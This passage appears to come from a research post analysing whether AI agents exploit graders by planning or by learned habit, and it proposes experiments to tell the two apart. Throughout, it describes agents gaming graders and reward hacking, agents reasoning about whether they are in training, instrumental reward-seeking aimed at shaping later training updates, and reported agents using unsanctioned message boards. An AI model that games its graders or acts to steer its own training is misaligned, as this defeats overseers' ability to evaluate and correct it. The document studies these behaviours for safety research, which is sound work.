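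Written reasoning can also be hard to interpret even when it discusses grading. In a March 2026 post about late checkpoints from the same o3 run, OpenAI reported reasoning so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training. A model could also recognise an alignment test but be wrong about which behaviour the test rewarded.

### What each reading means for the formal models

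If agents plan exploits, calculating the best policy helps predict what they will do. A POMDP includes the agent's beliefs about the grader, so it predicts that the agent will change its behaviour when it learns something new about the grader, without further training. Removing exploits from the training data would then give limited protection, since the agent could work out a new exploit when it met a weak grader.

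The planning agent's horizon also matters, and it may differ from the optimisation horizon used in training. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* distinguishes terminal reward-seeking, in which a model tries to please the grader for its own sake, from instrumental reward-seeking, in which it does so to achieve something later. Current models probably show mostly the terminal kind. An agent that wants only a good score on the present task can reasonably be modelled as maximising the return of a single episode. For an agent that behaves well now to influence later training, the model must continue after the episode ends and treat the training update as part of the environment.

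If exploits are habits, an agent's behavior depends mainly on how it behaved before training, which exploits it happened to sample, and how the update distributed credit among its actions, so the best policy is a poor guide to what the agent will do. Two agents with the same proxy and environment can turn out differently because one came across an exploit early. In Wordle, an agent that has cheated once and nearly always cheats afterwards could be following a plan or a habit. Catching the first few exploits in training would be more valuable if it is a habit, because habits need repeated rewards to form.

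The evidence fits a mixture of planning and chance discovery better than either alone. Redwood Research's models learned a specific exploit through reinforcement, and then showed a general sensitivity to graders on tasks where that exploit was no use. In the formula $zs + (1-z)ab$, $z$ is how often the agent reasons about its grader, and predicting it requires a model of the learning process. A POMDP helps to predict $s$, which depends on what the agent does once it reasons this way. Training on easy exploits can therefore make an agent more likely to use hard ones. If training on one-step exploits raised $z$ from 1% to 20%, the two-step exploit would occur in about 500 episodes in 10,000 instead of 26, even if the agent had never received a reward for it.

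### Tests that would separate planning from habit

Researchers could start by counting how often the agent takes each step of an exploit before training has rewarded any exploit. If the build and the rewriting each occur in about 1.5% of episodes and are independent, about 7 of 30,000 episodes should contain both. If the agent reasons about its grader in 1% of episodes, as in the earlier example, about 78 should. A persistent agent would also combine the steps more often than chance predicts, so researchers should record failed tries as well. If random tries succeed 1% of the time, the first success takes 100 tries on average, so an agent that usually succeeds within five is choosing its actions better than at random.

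Researchers could then test for preparation directly by implanting beliefs in the model. The exploit should be of a kind the model never met in training, with a set-up step that is useless for honest work. One copy of the model would be taught that the grader accepts the exploit's result, and another copy that the grader rejects it. An agent that plans should take the set-up step mainly in the first case. If both copies take it equally often, habit or undirected persistence is the better explanation. Researchers could also suppress the model's internal representation of the grader just before the set-up step, and check on unrelated tasks that this hadn't reduced the model's general capability.

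For agents already in use, the evidence would have to come from training records. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how those motives arose from training and deployment. OpenAI has said of the July incident that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards in training in May. Records from that training could show whether the agents were reasoning about their scorer before their first successful exploits, or began to do so only after training had rewarded those exploits.
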